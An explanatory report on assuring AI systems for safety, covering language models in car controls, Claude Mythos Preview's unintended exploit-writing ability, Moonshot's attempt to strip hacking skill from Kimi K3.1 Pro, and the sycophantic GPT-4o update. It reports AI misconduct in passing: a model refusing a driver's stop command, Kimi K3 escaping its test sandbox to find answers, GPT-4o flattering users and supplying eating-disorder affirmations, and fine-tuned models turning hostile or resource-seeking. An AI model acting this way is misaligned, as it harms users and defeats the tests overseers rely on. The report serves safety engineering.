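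A carmaker cannot simply train the model never to refuse, because some commands are dangerous. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who tells the car to reverse when a pedestrian is behind it. The paper studies SimLingo, a model that drives a simulated car using camera images and spoken-style instructions. Conventional hazard analysis covers only dangerous events, so the paper extends it to include "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car accepts a safe instruction. The safety case then needs evidence both that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones, for manoeuvres such as overtaking, reversing and stopping.

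The same instruction can be safe in one traffic situation and dangerous in another, so a justified refusal has to depend on the traffic. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal could not have depended on it, because the system that processed the command had no camera. SimLingo has a camera, but engineers still have to label instructions as safe or dangerous in each context. Such labelling is feasible for a short list of manoeuvres but much harder for everything a driver might say. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately hostile instructions to future work.

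### What the integrator cannot inspect

The SMIRK team could trace its data requirements to the images it had generated. A carmaker that uses GPT-5.2 can't do anything similar, because the provider chose the data and training methods with no particular vehicle in mind and gives integrators little technical information about the model. In AMLAS terms, the data and training stages took place at another company before the carmaker's project began. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) describes this as a general problem for engineers who build closed models into safety-critical systems.

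Feakins and colleagues divide the integrator's task in two, using McDermid and colleagues' distinction between upstream and downstream safety. The carmaker must show that the car is safe in traffic, which is ordinary downstream work. It must also deal with upstream behaviour, such as unnecessary refusals, without access to the process that produced it.

Some models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained network. A carmaker using one can keep a version fixed or train it further, whereas the provider of a closed model controls when it changes. But the range of possible inputs and outputs remains enormous, and engineers have few ways to change one behaviour without affecting others. Feakins and colleagues cite earlier research in which further training on apparently harmless data had unintended effects. Retraining a model to stop on command could therefore introduce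 new faults, so the carmaker would have to repeat its tests.

With a closed model, the integrator can choose among products, test them, write instructions for them and monitor what they do. Written instructions are the easiest of these measures and perhaps the weakest, because they work only if the model follows them. Feakins and colleagues cite a comparison of such instructions to having a fox guard the henhouse, but note that they have had some success outside safety-critical systems.

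### Value alignment in a car standard

ISO/PAS 8800, the document on AI in road vehicles, includes the concept of value alignment. It defines this as behaviour that matches human values and what people expect the system to do. Feakins and colleagues examined the five methods it suggests and what each would mean for a language model:

- Adversarial testing looks for harmful behaviour, either in the model generally or in the vehicle. An integrator can do the second kind itself.
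- An ethical framework helps engineers argue that the system's use is acceptable. Researchers have published several.
- Value specification would, in practice, mean written instructions to the model, which remain untested in safety-critical use.
- Reward modelling means training the model on human judgements of its answers. This takes a lot of resources, and usually only the provider can do it.
- Robustness testing checks how consistently the model performs a well-defined task.

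An ISO draft from August 2024 covered "Alignment of intention" in about one page of an informative annex, which offered advice but set no requirements. The annex remained informative in the published edition. In the introduction to that edition, ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on every product. ISO therefore concentrates on principles that help engineers construct an argument for their own project.

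ISO excluded the development of AI elements outside the vehicle from the document's scope, so it appears not to cover how a provider develops a model that runs on the provider's own servers. Engineers may still use the document as a reference where no more specific guidance exists.

Like AMLAS, the document takes the hazard analysis and the system-level safety requirements as given. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) criticise it for giving no method to connect those requirements with measurements of the AI component. They recommend first describing how the vehicle must behave, without reference to the technology it uses. For Talk2Drive, an engineer might require the car to begin braking within a stated time after the driver asks it to stop. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal and Gemini's long delays would then violate the same requirement, and engineers could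 detect both failures without a theory of human values. Value alignment is harder to replace when the driver's remarks are vague, because engineers cannot write down the right response in advance.

ISO has begun work on a fuller standard and, in October 2026, registered projects for vocabulary and general requirements. According to the scope of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, the general requirements will apply to any AI technology, and later parts can add detail for particular methods.

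### A safety argument with missing support

Feakins and colleagues wrote a safety argument for a car with a language model in its controls, to find out where the evidence is insufficient. Its top-level claim is that the feature is acceptably safe in a particular vehicle and a defined use. They then consider two possible causes of one hazardous event, delayed steering. The model's values may be misaligned, or it may respond too slowly.

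To control misalignment, the carmaker would have to select a suitable model, evaluate it and add safeguards. There is little experience of selecting models for this purpose, and the evaluation produced repeated errors, so the carmaker would need to train the model further for this task. The claim about a safety monitor also lacks support, because nobody has established how the monitor would work. It would have to detect that a lane change was the wrong response to a remark, which may be as difficult as interpreting the remark correctly.

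The carmaker could control delay by using faster computers, choosing a faster model and continuing to test the system in service. These are familiar engineering methods, but the claim is unsupported for most of the models because their measured delays are too long. It could be supported later if smaller or more efficient models respond quickly enough.

The refusal to stop doesn't fit this argument well, because it involves braking and the chosen hazard involves steering. A full safety case would need a separate branch for stop commands, and others for problems such as invented facts and deliberate attacks. Feakins and colleagues say they cover only two of many potential hazards.

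### Whether broad knowledge helps in rare situations

General models might also make driving safer. Developers can't foresee every situation on an open road, and Nolte and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of assuring automated cars to this, whatever technology the cars use. A narrow detector learns only the categories its developers label, but a model with broad knowledge of the world might make sense of a scene they hadn't thought of, such as an unusual construction closure, and avoid an accident that a narrower system would cause.

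The most relevant evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and produce driving actions. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that NVIDIA built from a model that can discuss images. The driving model writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, then plans the car's path for the next six seconds. NVIDIA trained and tested it on 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries.

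In a set of difficult situations, the model's planned path was on average 0.87 metres from the one a human driver took, compared with 0.99 metres for a version that planned paths without explanations, an improvement of about 12%. On more ordinary driving, the improvement was about 5%, so the explanations helped more in the difficult cases. In simulations where the model controlled the car, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. It also ran in a real car with a delay of 99 milliseconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels less than three metres. NVIDIA's researchers also mention Poutine, a model that reasons in a similar way and won Waymo's 2025 challenge for camera-based driving.

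These results are more direct evidence for the value of reasoning about driving than for the value of general knowledge. In the tests on difficult situations, both versions of Alpamayo-R1 were the same size and learned from the same kind of driving data, but only one learned to explain its decisions, so the improvement measures the value of that training. A test of general knowledge would have to compare models with and without the broad training while keeping their driving data the same. NVIDIA did find that larger models performed better, but a model's size is not a measure of how broad its knowledge is.

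NVIDIA also changed the general model extensively. Ordinary vision-language models process several cameras inefficiently and are too slow if they write out each point of a path as text. NVIDIA added a separate component to plan the path and trained the model on explanations tied to visible causes. After the first stage of this training, the model's explanations could still include causes that were not in the scene, or its planned path could contradict its explanation. Further training improved the agreement between explanations and actions by 37%.

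The developer of such a system has much more control than an integrator who connects a chatbot to a car. The developer chooses the driving data, defines the output as a path, and decides when to release a new version. Premises 1 and 4 (a defined function and a fixed configuration) therefore largely hold again, although the knowledge inherited from the original model is still hard to trace.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that driving models may also inherit a tendency to perceive objects that do not exist or to misread traffic. A car could then brake for nothing or fail to detect a pedestrian, the same two hazards that the SMIRK team identified for its much simpler system. The survey also reports a successful attack on a driving model using a method developed to defeat the safeguards of language models. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*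 (2025), another survey, reports that these systems generalise better but lists reliable performance in rare situations as an unsolved problem. A 35% reduction in how often a simulated car leaves the road is evidence of progress, but a safety case also needs to show how often a real car would still do so on the roads where it will drive.

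## Capabilities that appeared without a requirement: Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic did not offer it to the public, mainly because it was so good at finding software flaws and writing programs that exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. That conflicts with premise 3 (traceability), which requires engineers to account for any behaviour that nobody specified, even if it works perfectly.

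### Unintended function in aircraft software

Aviation authorities accept DO-178C as a way to show that a commercial aircraft's software is fit for certification. Under DO-178C, developers divide the system's requirements into high-level and then low-level software requirements, and write code to meet them. They record the links at each step, so an auditor can pick any routine and trace it to the requirement it serves.

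Developers also look for code that has no such link. In structural coverage analysis, they run tests written from the requirements and record which parts of the code the tests execute. If the tests never run some of the code, the developers have to find out why. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, in which case they add it. The code may be "dead", meaning that no input could ever run it, as when a programmer changes approach and leaves part of the old version behind. According to Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, nothing justifies dead code under the standard, and developers must deal with it. The code may also be "deactivated", meaning that it belongs to a different configuration of the product, in which case the developers must show that it cannot start running by accident in this one.

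In aviation, developers can keep a function that isn't in the original requirements, as long as it has been identified and assessed. They write a "derived requirement" for it and pass this to the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole system, who check whether the function creates a hazard.

Holloway's *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (NASA, 2019) sets out the more general scheme from which Bloomfield and Rushby took their checks of intent, correctness and innocuity. Innocuity is more lenient than a rule that everything unneeded must be removed, because it lets unneeded parts stay if they do no unacceptable harm. But engineers have to know what those parts are to judge whether they are harmful. They can read the index of Bloomfield and Rushby's mathematical library and consider the unneeded functions one at a time, but a language model has no such index of what it can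 do.

### A training objective without a list of functions

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. For each token, the model receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 0.11 if it was 90%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty, and at this stage nothing else specifies what the model should do.

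The text includes recipes, court judgments, chess games, computer programs and bug reports. Any ability that improves the predictions reduces the penalty. For example, a model that works out where a bug is can better predict the rest of the bug report. Training can therefore produce some ability to find bugs even if no developer intended it. Developers then train the model further on tasks such as answering questions and writing software that works. These tasks have clearer purposes, but they strengthen skills that are useful for many other tasks.

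SMIRK's pedestrian detector also learned from data, and nobody could trace its individual parameters to requirements. But it output only boxes marking pedestrians, so any unintended behaviour was still an error about where pedestrians were. A language model can output any text, including a working program.

Structural coverage analysis doesn't help here. The program that runs a language model is fairly short, and an ordinary prompt executes most of it. The model's abilities are in its parameters, and the same parameters contribute to many different tasks, so testers can't find an unused section of the model and ask what it is for.

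If a model succeeds at a task once, testers know that it has the ability. A failure proves much less, because the tester may have worded the request badly, allowed too little time or left out a tool that the model needed. Testers must also think of an ability before they can test for it, unless they discover it by accident. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports one such accident in August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped from the closed environment in which it was taking a test and found the answers online. Testers can keep adding to a list of abilities, but they cannot establish that the list is complete.

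### What the tests of Mythos Preview showed

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program or input that uses it. Anthropic had already tested whether its models could find vulnerabilities and write exploits, so it knew this kind of ability was possible, but it had not seen anything close to Mythos Preview's level. Its previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, almost never managed to write an exploit by itself.

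Carlini and colleagues compared the two models in two experiments. In the first, each model tried to write exploits for vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had already fixed these vulnerabilities in the next version. In the second, the models looked for ways to crash about a thousand open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. The researchers graded the crashes from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next.

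| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Crashes at tiers 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Crashes at tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Complete control (tier 5) | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview came close to the maximum score on most of Anthropic's older tests, so the researchers asked it to find unreported vulnerabilities in real software. This also ruled out a common problem with tests based on known vulnerabilities, where the model may reproduce the answer from its training data. The researchers gave the model a program's source code, a place to run it, and a prompt that was essentially a request to find a security vulnerability. The model then worked alone. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old vulnerability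 and several dozen other findings.

Professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's vulnerability reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Even Anthropic engineers with no formal security training got a complete, working exploit by asking the model to find a way to take over a remote computer and leaving it running overnight.

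The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model and found it more capable than earlier ones. When the testers told it to attack and gave it access to a vulnerable network, it could carry out a multi-stage attack. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks.

Carlini and colleagues attribute the new ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy (working through a long task without help). They add that the same improvements made the model better at both exploiting vulnerabilities and fixing them. An aircraft developer can usually delete an unwanted routine without losing the wanted ones, but in Mythos Preview, exploiting and fixing vulnerabilities seem to draw on largely the same skills.

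Anthropic's statement that it did not explicitly train for this ability does not rule out security material in the training data, and a model that learns from public software will inevitably see some. Whether or not the ability surprised the developers, traceability requires a written statement of what the model should be able to do and how far that should go, which an assessor can compare with the model itself. Anthropic wanted a model that was better at programming, and the hacking ability that came with this had no specified limit.

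### Restricted release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes how the company reached its decision. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable in general, so Anthropic, for the first time, spent 24 hours checking a model for harmful behaviour before staff could use it widely. It made an early version available internally on 24 February. It then found in testing that the model could discover and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers without help.

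Anthropic gave some organisations that maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. It hoped this would give defenders a lasting advantage. The terms allowed them to use the general-purpose model only for cybersecurity, an ability Anthropic had not set out to train.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was more concerned about the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an attack, and combine these into a complete one, than about its ability to find them. This matters for a hazard analysis because an attacker with only a list of vulnerabilities still has a lot of skilled work to do.

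Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research, but it did not require the restriction, and Anthropic states that the decision did not stem from it. Under that policy, the company had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. People noticed a dangerous ability and acted on it, much as aviation engineers would assess a derived requirement, but they could do this only for an ability they had found.

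Innocuity concerns an ability's impact, so the same model can satisfy it in one system and not in another. In Talk2Drive, where the model can only choose among a few driving scripts, the ability to write exploits would have little effect. Anthropic could not argue the same for a public release, because its customers use its models in many different systems and for many purposes. Instead, it controlled who could use the model.

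In June 2026, Anthropic released two successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic tested their safeguards against misuse for hacking and concluded that breaking them was extremely difficult, though not impossible. The closest equivalent in aviation to an ability blocked in this way is deactivated code, but developers of aircraft software only have to show that such code will not run by accident. Anthropic's safeguards have to withstand people who are deliberately trying to use the models for hacking, so the case for innocuity also cannot rely on premise 5 (an environment that is not hostile).

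### How large the jump was

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests and was released without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and considers finding vulnerabilities separately from exploiting them.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and plotted the models' scores by date. Since early 2025 the scores had followed a roughly straight line. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Part of the earlier confusion came from comparisons that used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the first benchmarks were also too easy to separate the best models, and the gap became clear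 after researchers published harder ones.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use, and the same spending on older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities. One security company found that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic presented. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used other AI tools on it before Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

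Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding vulnerabilities, but that earlier models were too. Its clearer advantages are that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which vulnerabilities are serious, which saves human reviewers a lot of time. This complicates the idea that the capability appeared suddenly, because Mythos Preview seems to have combined a skill that models already had with a much stronger ability to exploit the vulnerabilities it finds. The combination was more dangerous than either ability alone.

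### Removing the material from training

If developers could remove an unwanted ability from a model, they could treat that ability much as aviation treats dead code. Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The model has open weights, so Moonshot can't withdraw it or control its use once people have downloaded it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

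*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as the company increased the amount of later-stage training. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Maier comments that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, but the security tasks make this a less clear case of an untrained ability than Mythos Preview. Moonshot removed the security material from both sources and kept the general coding tasks.

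It then compared the released version with one trained with the security material left in. The test used recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, including the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write an exploit that would let an attacker run any program. The version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of tasks, the released version on 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, on 33.3%.

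Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points from one model to the next. The removal prevented 9.5 points of that rise, or about a sixth. It looks more effective when measured by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's count, a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so the removal took Kimi K3.1 Pro from above that model to below it. The released model can still write working exploits for most of the vulnerabilities in the test.

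An aircraft developer who deletes dead code expects none of it to remain, but most of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability did. This is probably because exploiting a program requires much of the same knowledge as writing one, and Moonshot wanted the model to excel at programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a demanding test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Removing the rest of the hacking ability might have made the model worse at programming.

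The experiment was not the strongest possible test of removal, because Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, and the new model started with whatever security knowledge K3 already had. Filtering the training data from the start might achieve more, particularly for dangerous facts that a model could not easily infer. Even then, a model can use such facts if a search tool supplies them, and users of an open model can train it on the missing material.

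Moonshot's standard for success also differed from innocuity. The company points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Staying behind such models may be a sensible rule for releases, since it limits how much any one release adds to what attackers can already do. But the rule allows more dangerous abilities whenever competitors' models improve, whereas innocuity requires an argument that the impact itself is acceptable.

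### Whether developers can predict specific abilities

Developers could still write requirements for abilities they do not train directly if they could predict those abilities. Researchers once debated whether they could, in a debate about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) used the term for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, such as some kinds of arithmetic. Performance stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply, so developers could not predict these abilities from the results of smaller models.

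Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharp rise often came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and an answer counts only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, completes the task with probability p^20. As p rises from 90% to 95% and then 99%, the rate of correct answers rises from 12% to 36% and then 82%, so gradual improvement in each step looks like a jump in the score. Under scoring that gave partial credit, many of the supposed jumps became smooth curves.

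This explanation helps researchers forecast progress, but it does not remove the safety problem. An exploit that is almost right usually doesn't work, so the harm depends on the all-or-nothing score. Anthropic's crash experiment shows the same pattern. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, crashes at the two lowest tiers a little more than doubled, while complete takeovers went from zero to ten.

The dispute was also mainly about model size, which is now only one of the things developers change. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3, and further training alone more than doubled its score on exploits.

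To write a useful requirement, a developer would need to know roughly how well a planned model will perform a particular task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined earlier attempts to predict larger models' performance on specific tasks from that of smaller models. They found predictable improvement in only 39% of cases.

Forecasts specific to hacking also have large errors. On Epoch AI's trend, a model as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits was due in about November 2026, but it arrived in April. A company that planned to have its safeguards ready by the forecast date would have been seven months late. The trend also follows the best models across the industry, so it gives a developer little information about what its own next training run will produce.

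Some benchmarks provide no trend to extrapolate. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can complete a long cyberattack from start to finish. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025 and that the first successes came a few months later. Epoch AI lists scores of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Nobody could have predicted those scores from the earlier zeros. A test that counted the completed steps of each attack might have shown the progress earlier, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but someone would have had to build it in advance.

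Moonshot saw its model's hacking ability rise steadily during training, which offers more hope for abilities that developers already know about. A developer who measures an ability at regular intervals could set a limit in advance and stop or change the training when the model approaches it. This would be a real requirement with a test, even without a good long-range forecast. But it would cover only the abilities someone had written a test for, while innocuity applies to all abilities.

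## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and had to undo the change within days because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account from 29 April, reported that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, described the company's training and testing in more detail.

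The episode concerns premise 4 (a fixed configuration whose changes the integrator controls). OpenAI was both provider and integrator of ChatGPT, so it controlled every change, yet it still released one with an unintended effect. A company that builds a product on someone else's model has much less control.

### What OpenAI changed and tested

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had released five major updates focused on its personality and helpfulness. For each update, OpenAI trained the model further, first on examples of ideal responses and then with reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning stage, OpenAI used several reward signals to score answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them.

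The April update combined several changes, which OpenAI hoped would make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new signal probably increased the sycophancy further, it said, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

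Before the release, OpenAI checked the model in four ways:

- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, but also with high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health.
- Expert testers talked to the model at length. Some thought that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style.
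- A small number of ChatGPT users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The testers' unease was the only warning, and OpenAI decided that the good scores and the users' approval outweighed it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

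The user trial was a poor safeguard against this fault. It measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which training had also used as a reward signal. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in such a trial even if its answers had become worse.

The missing test was also a failure of ordinary traceability. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but an aviation auditor tracing that requirement to its tests would have found none.

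OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, which it supplied.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Few makers of physical products could correct a fault so fast, but millions of people had already used the faulty version.

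OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if the only evidence is the judgement of its testers. The second promise matters more for faults nobody has thought of yet.

### Change control for safety-related software

A supplier that wants to change the software in a brake controller has to follow a formal procedure. Guidance from CASS (2023), a scheme for assessing products against IEC 61508, describes these steps:

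1. Someone submits a request that gives the reason for the change, its scope and the hazards it may affect.
2. Engineers carry out an impact analysis.
3. An authorised person approves or rejects the change.
4. Engineers make the change, then test the changed parts, any other parts it affects and the complete system, to the extent that the required safety level demands.
5. They record the results against the exact revision of the software and hardware they tested.

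IEC 61508 defines impact analysis as determining how a change to one function or component will affect others, in the same system and elsewhere. The functional safety company exida says the analysis must identify which software modules are affected and which earlier safety activities engineers have to repeat.

The analysis saves work by showing engineers which regression tests to run. These tests check whether a change has broken something that used to work. Suppose an engineer alters the routine that smooths wheel-speed sensor readings. The traceability records show that anti-lock braking uses those readings, so the engineer repeats the braking tests. The handbrake warning light does not use them, so its old test results remain valid. Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues warn in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?* that the analysis becomes extremely difficult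 and costly without traceability information.

The procedure for cars is similar. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* covers each change from the request to the final documentation, and also the agreements between a carmaker and its suppliers. The carmaker can then decide whether a supplier's new version goes into its cars.

OpenAI took some of these steps, including testing many small changes separately and making a deliberate decision to release. But its account describes regular categories of tests and mentions none chosen because of the new reward signal. An analyst who asked what that signal might do could well have thought of sycophancy. Impact analysis could therefore have suggested an extra test, but it could not have justified skipping any of the others.

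### Why any behaviour might change

The wheel-speed routine and the warning light are separate pieces of code, but in a language model many behaviours depend on the same parameters. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) warns that changing those parameters can alter behaviour anywhere. Kaplan describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humanity. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training.

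Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code had relatively little effect on models in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Other researchers later found that training on bad medical advice affected one of those models, so an analyst can't assume that a model that resists one kind of training data will resist another.

Kaplan's own experiment shows how testers can miss such a change. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. The harmful advice made the models more likely to seek resources for themselves and to comply with harmful requests. In a preliminary run, an overall score for seven kinds of behaviour did not change, because the effect was concentrated in a few of them.

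One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. Its answers looked normal with reasoning switched on, even when three-quarters of the advice in its training was harmful, but with reasoning off its behaviour shifted steadily as that share rose. The reasoning setting is therefore part of the configuration, and an integrator who turns it down to save time needs new tests.

An accurate impact analysis of a training change would have to list every behaviour as possibly affected. IEC 61508 allows for this, since engineers can return to an early phase and retest the whole product. The provider of a general-purpose model cannot retest everything, because it has no complete list of what the model does. An integrator with one narrow use can define what to test, but it may have to repeat all the tests for every update.

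### Repeating 30,000 tests

Suppose a gas company uses a general-purpose model to advise people who report a smell of gas. It tests the model on 30,000 messages that represent the reports it expects, and finds no dangerous advice. By the 3/p rule, it can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. If the provider then updates the model, those results still support only the old version, and the company would have to start testing again to make the same claim about the new one.

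At one minute each, checking 30,000 answers would take one person 500 hours, or twelve and a half 40-hour weeks. GPT-4o received five major updates in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. At that pace, one full-time checker would never finish a version before the next arrived. A team of five could finish in two and a half weeks.

Repeating the test takes much less work if the model only has to label each message as urgent or not, because a program can compare the labels with the right answers. But the company cannot keep testing with the same messages if it also uses them to improve its instructions to the model. The instructions would be fitted to the test, and the results would make the system look more reliable than it is.

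CASS accepts operating experience from several releases of a program only with a quantitative justification for treating them as one, so the company would need such a justification to reuse evidence from the old version. Let p be the old version's failure probability, and let d be the probability that an input makes the new version fail where the old one succeeded. The new version's failure probability is then at most p + d. To show with 95% confidence that d is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 comparisons without a new failure. Testing the new version from scratch would have taken the same effort and given a tighter limit on its failure probability.

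A smaller set of tests can still give an early warning. Kaplan's method reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points with a modest number of questions, but a rise of even one percentage point in dangerous advice would already be 100 times the gas company's limit.

### How much a served model can vary

Most integrators reach a closed model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the provider's computers. They may not know when the model changes. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) drew attention to this problem in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. One task was to decide whether a number was prime or composite. Another was to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval, meaning numbers that eventually reach 1 when you repeatedly add up the squares of their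 digits.

| Correct answers | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* concluded that the models' behaviour had changed but that the study gave no evidence of a loss of capability, although some readers had taken the study as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse. It objected that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so a change in its guesses looked like a collapse in accuracy. The critics also tested 500 composite numbers and found all four versions equally poor.

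The table shows results from a revised version of the study, which included 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's score still fell sharply, probably because the two teams chose different composites. The critics left out numbers with factors below 30, while Chen and colleagues included easy ones, such as even numbers, which the March version could recognise. In June, GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so it scored about the same as if it had always answered "composite". It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average response had shrunk from 638 characters to 4.

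The critics acknowledge that the distinction between behaviour and capability does not help an integrator whose product has stopped working. For example, the newer GPT-4 added explanatory text to its code. The code may have been correct, but a product that ran the whole output as a program would have failed.

Those two versions of GPT-4 had separate names, but Kaplan describes a later study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

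Researchers have developed statistical tests of whether an API serves the model it names. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares responses from a trusted copy of the model with responses from the service to test whether both come from the same distribution. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) applies this approach to companies that host open-weight models. These companies could save money by quantising a model, which means storing its parameters with less precision.

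A dishonest host could make the substitution hard to detect by recognising test questions and treating them differently, or by mixing responses from the real model and a substitute (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025). An integrator using a closed model also has no trusted copy, so it can only compare new responses with its own records of earlier ones.

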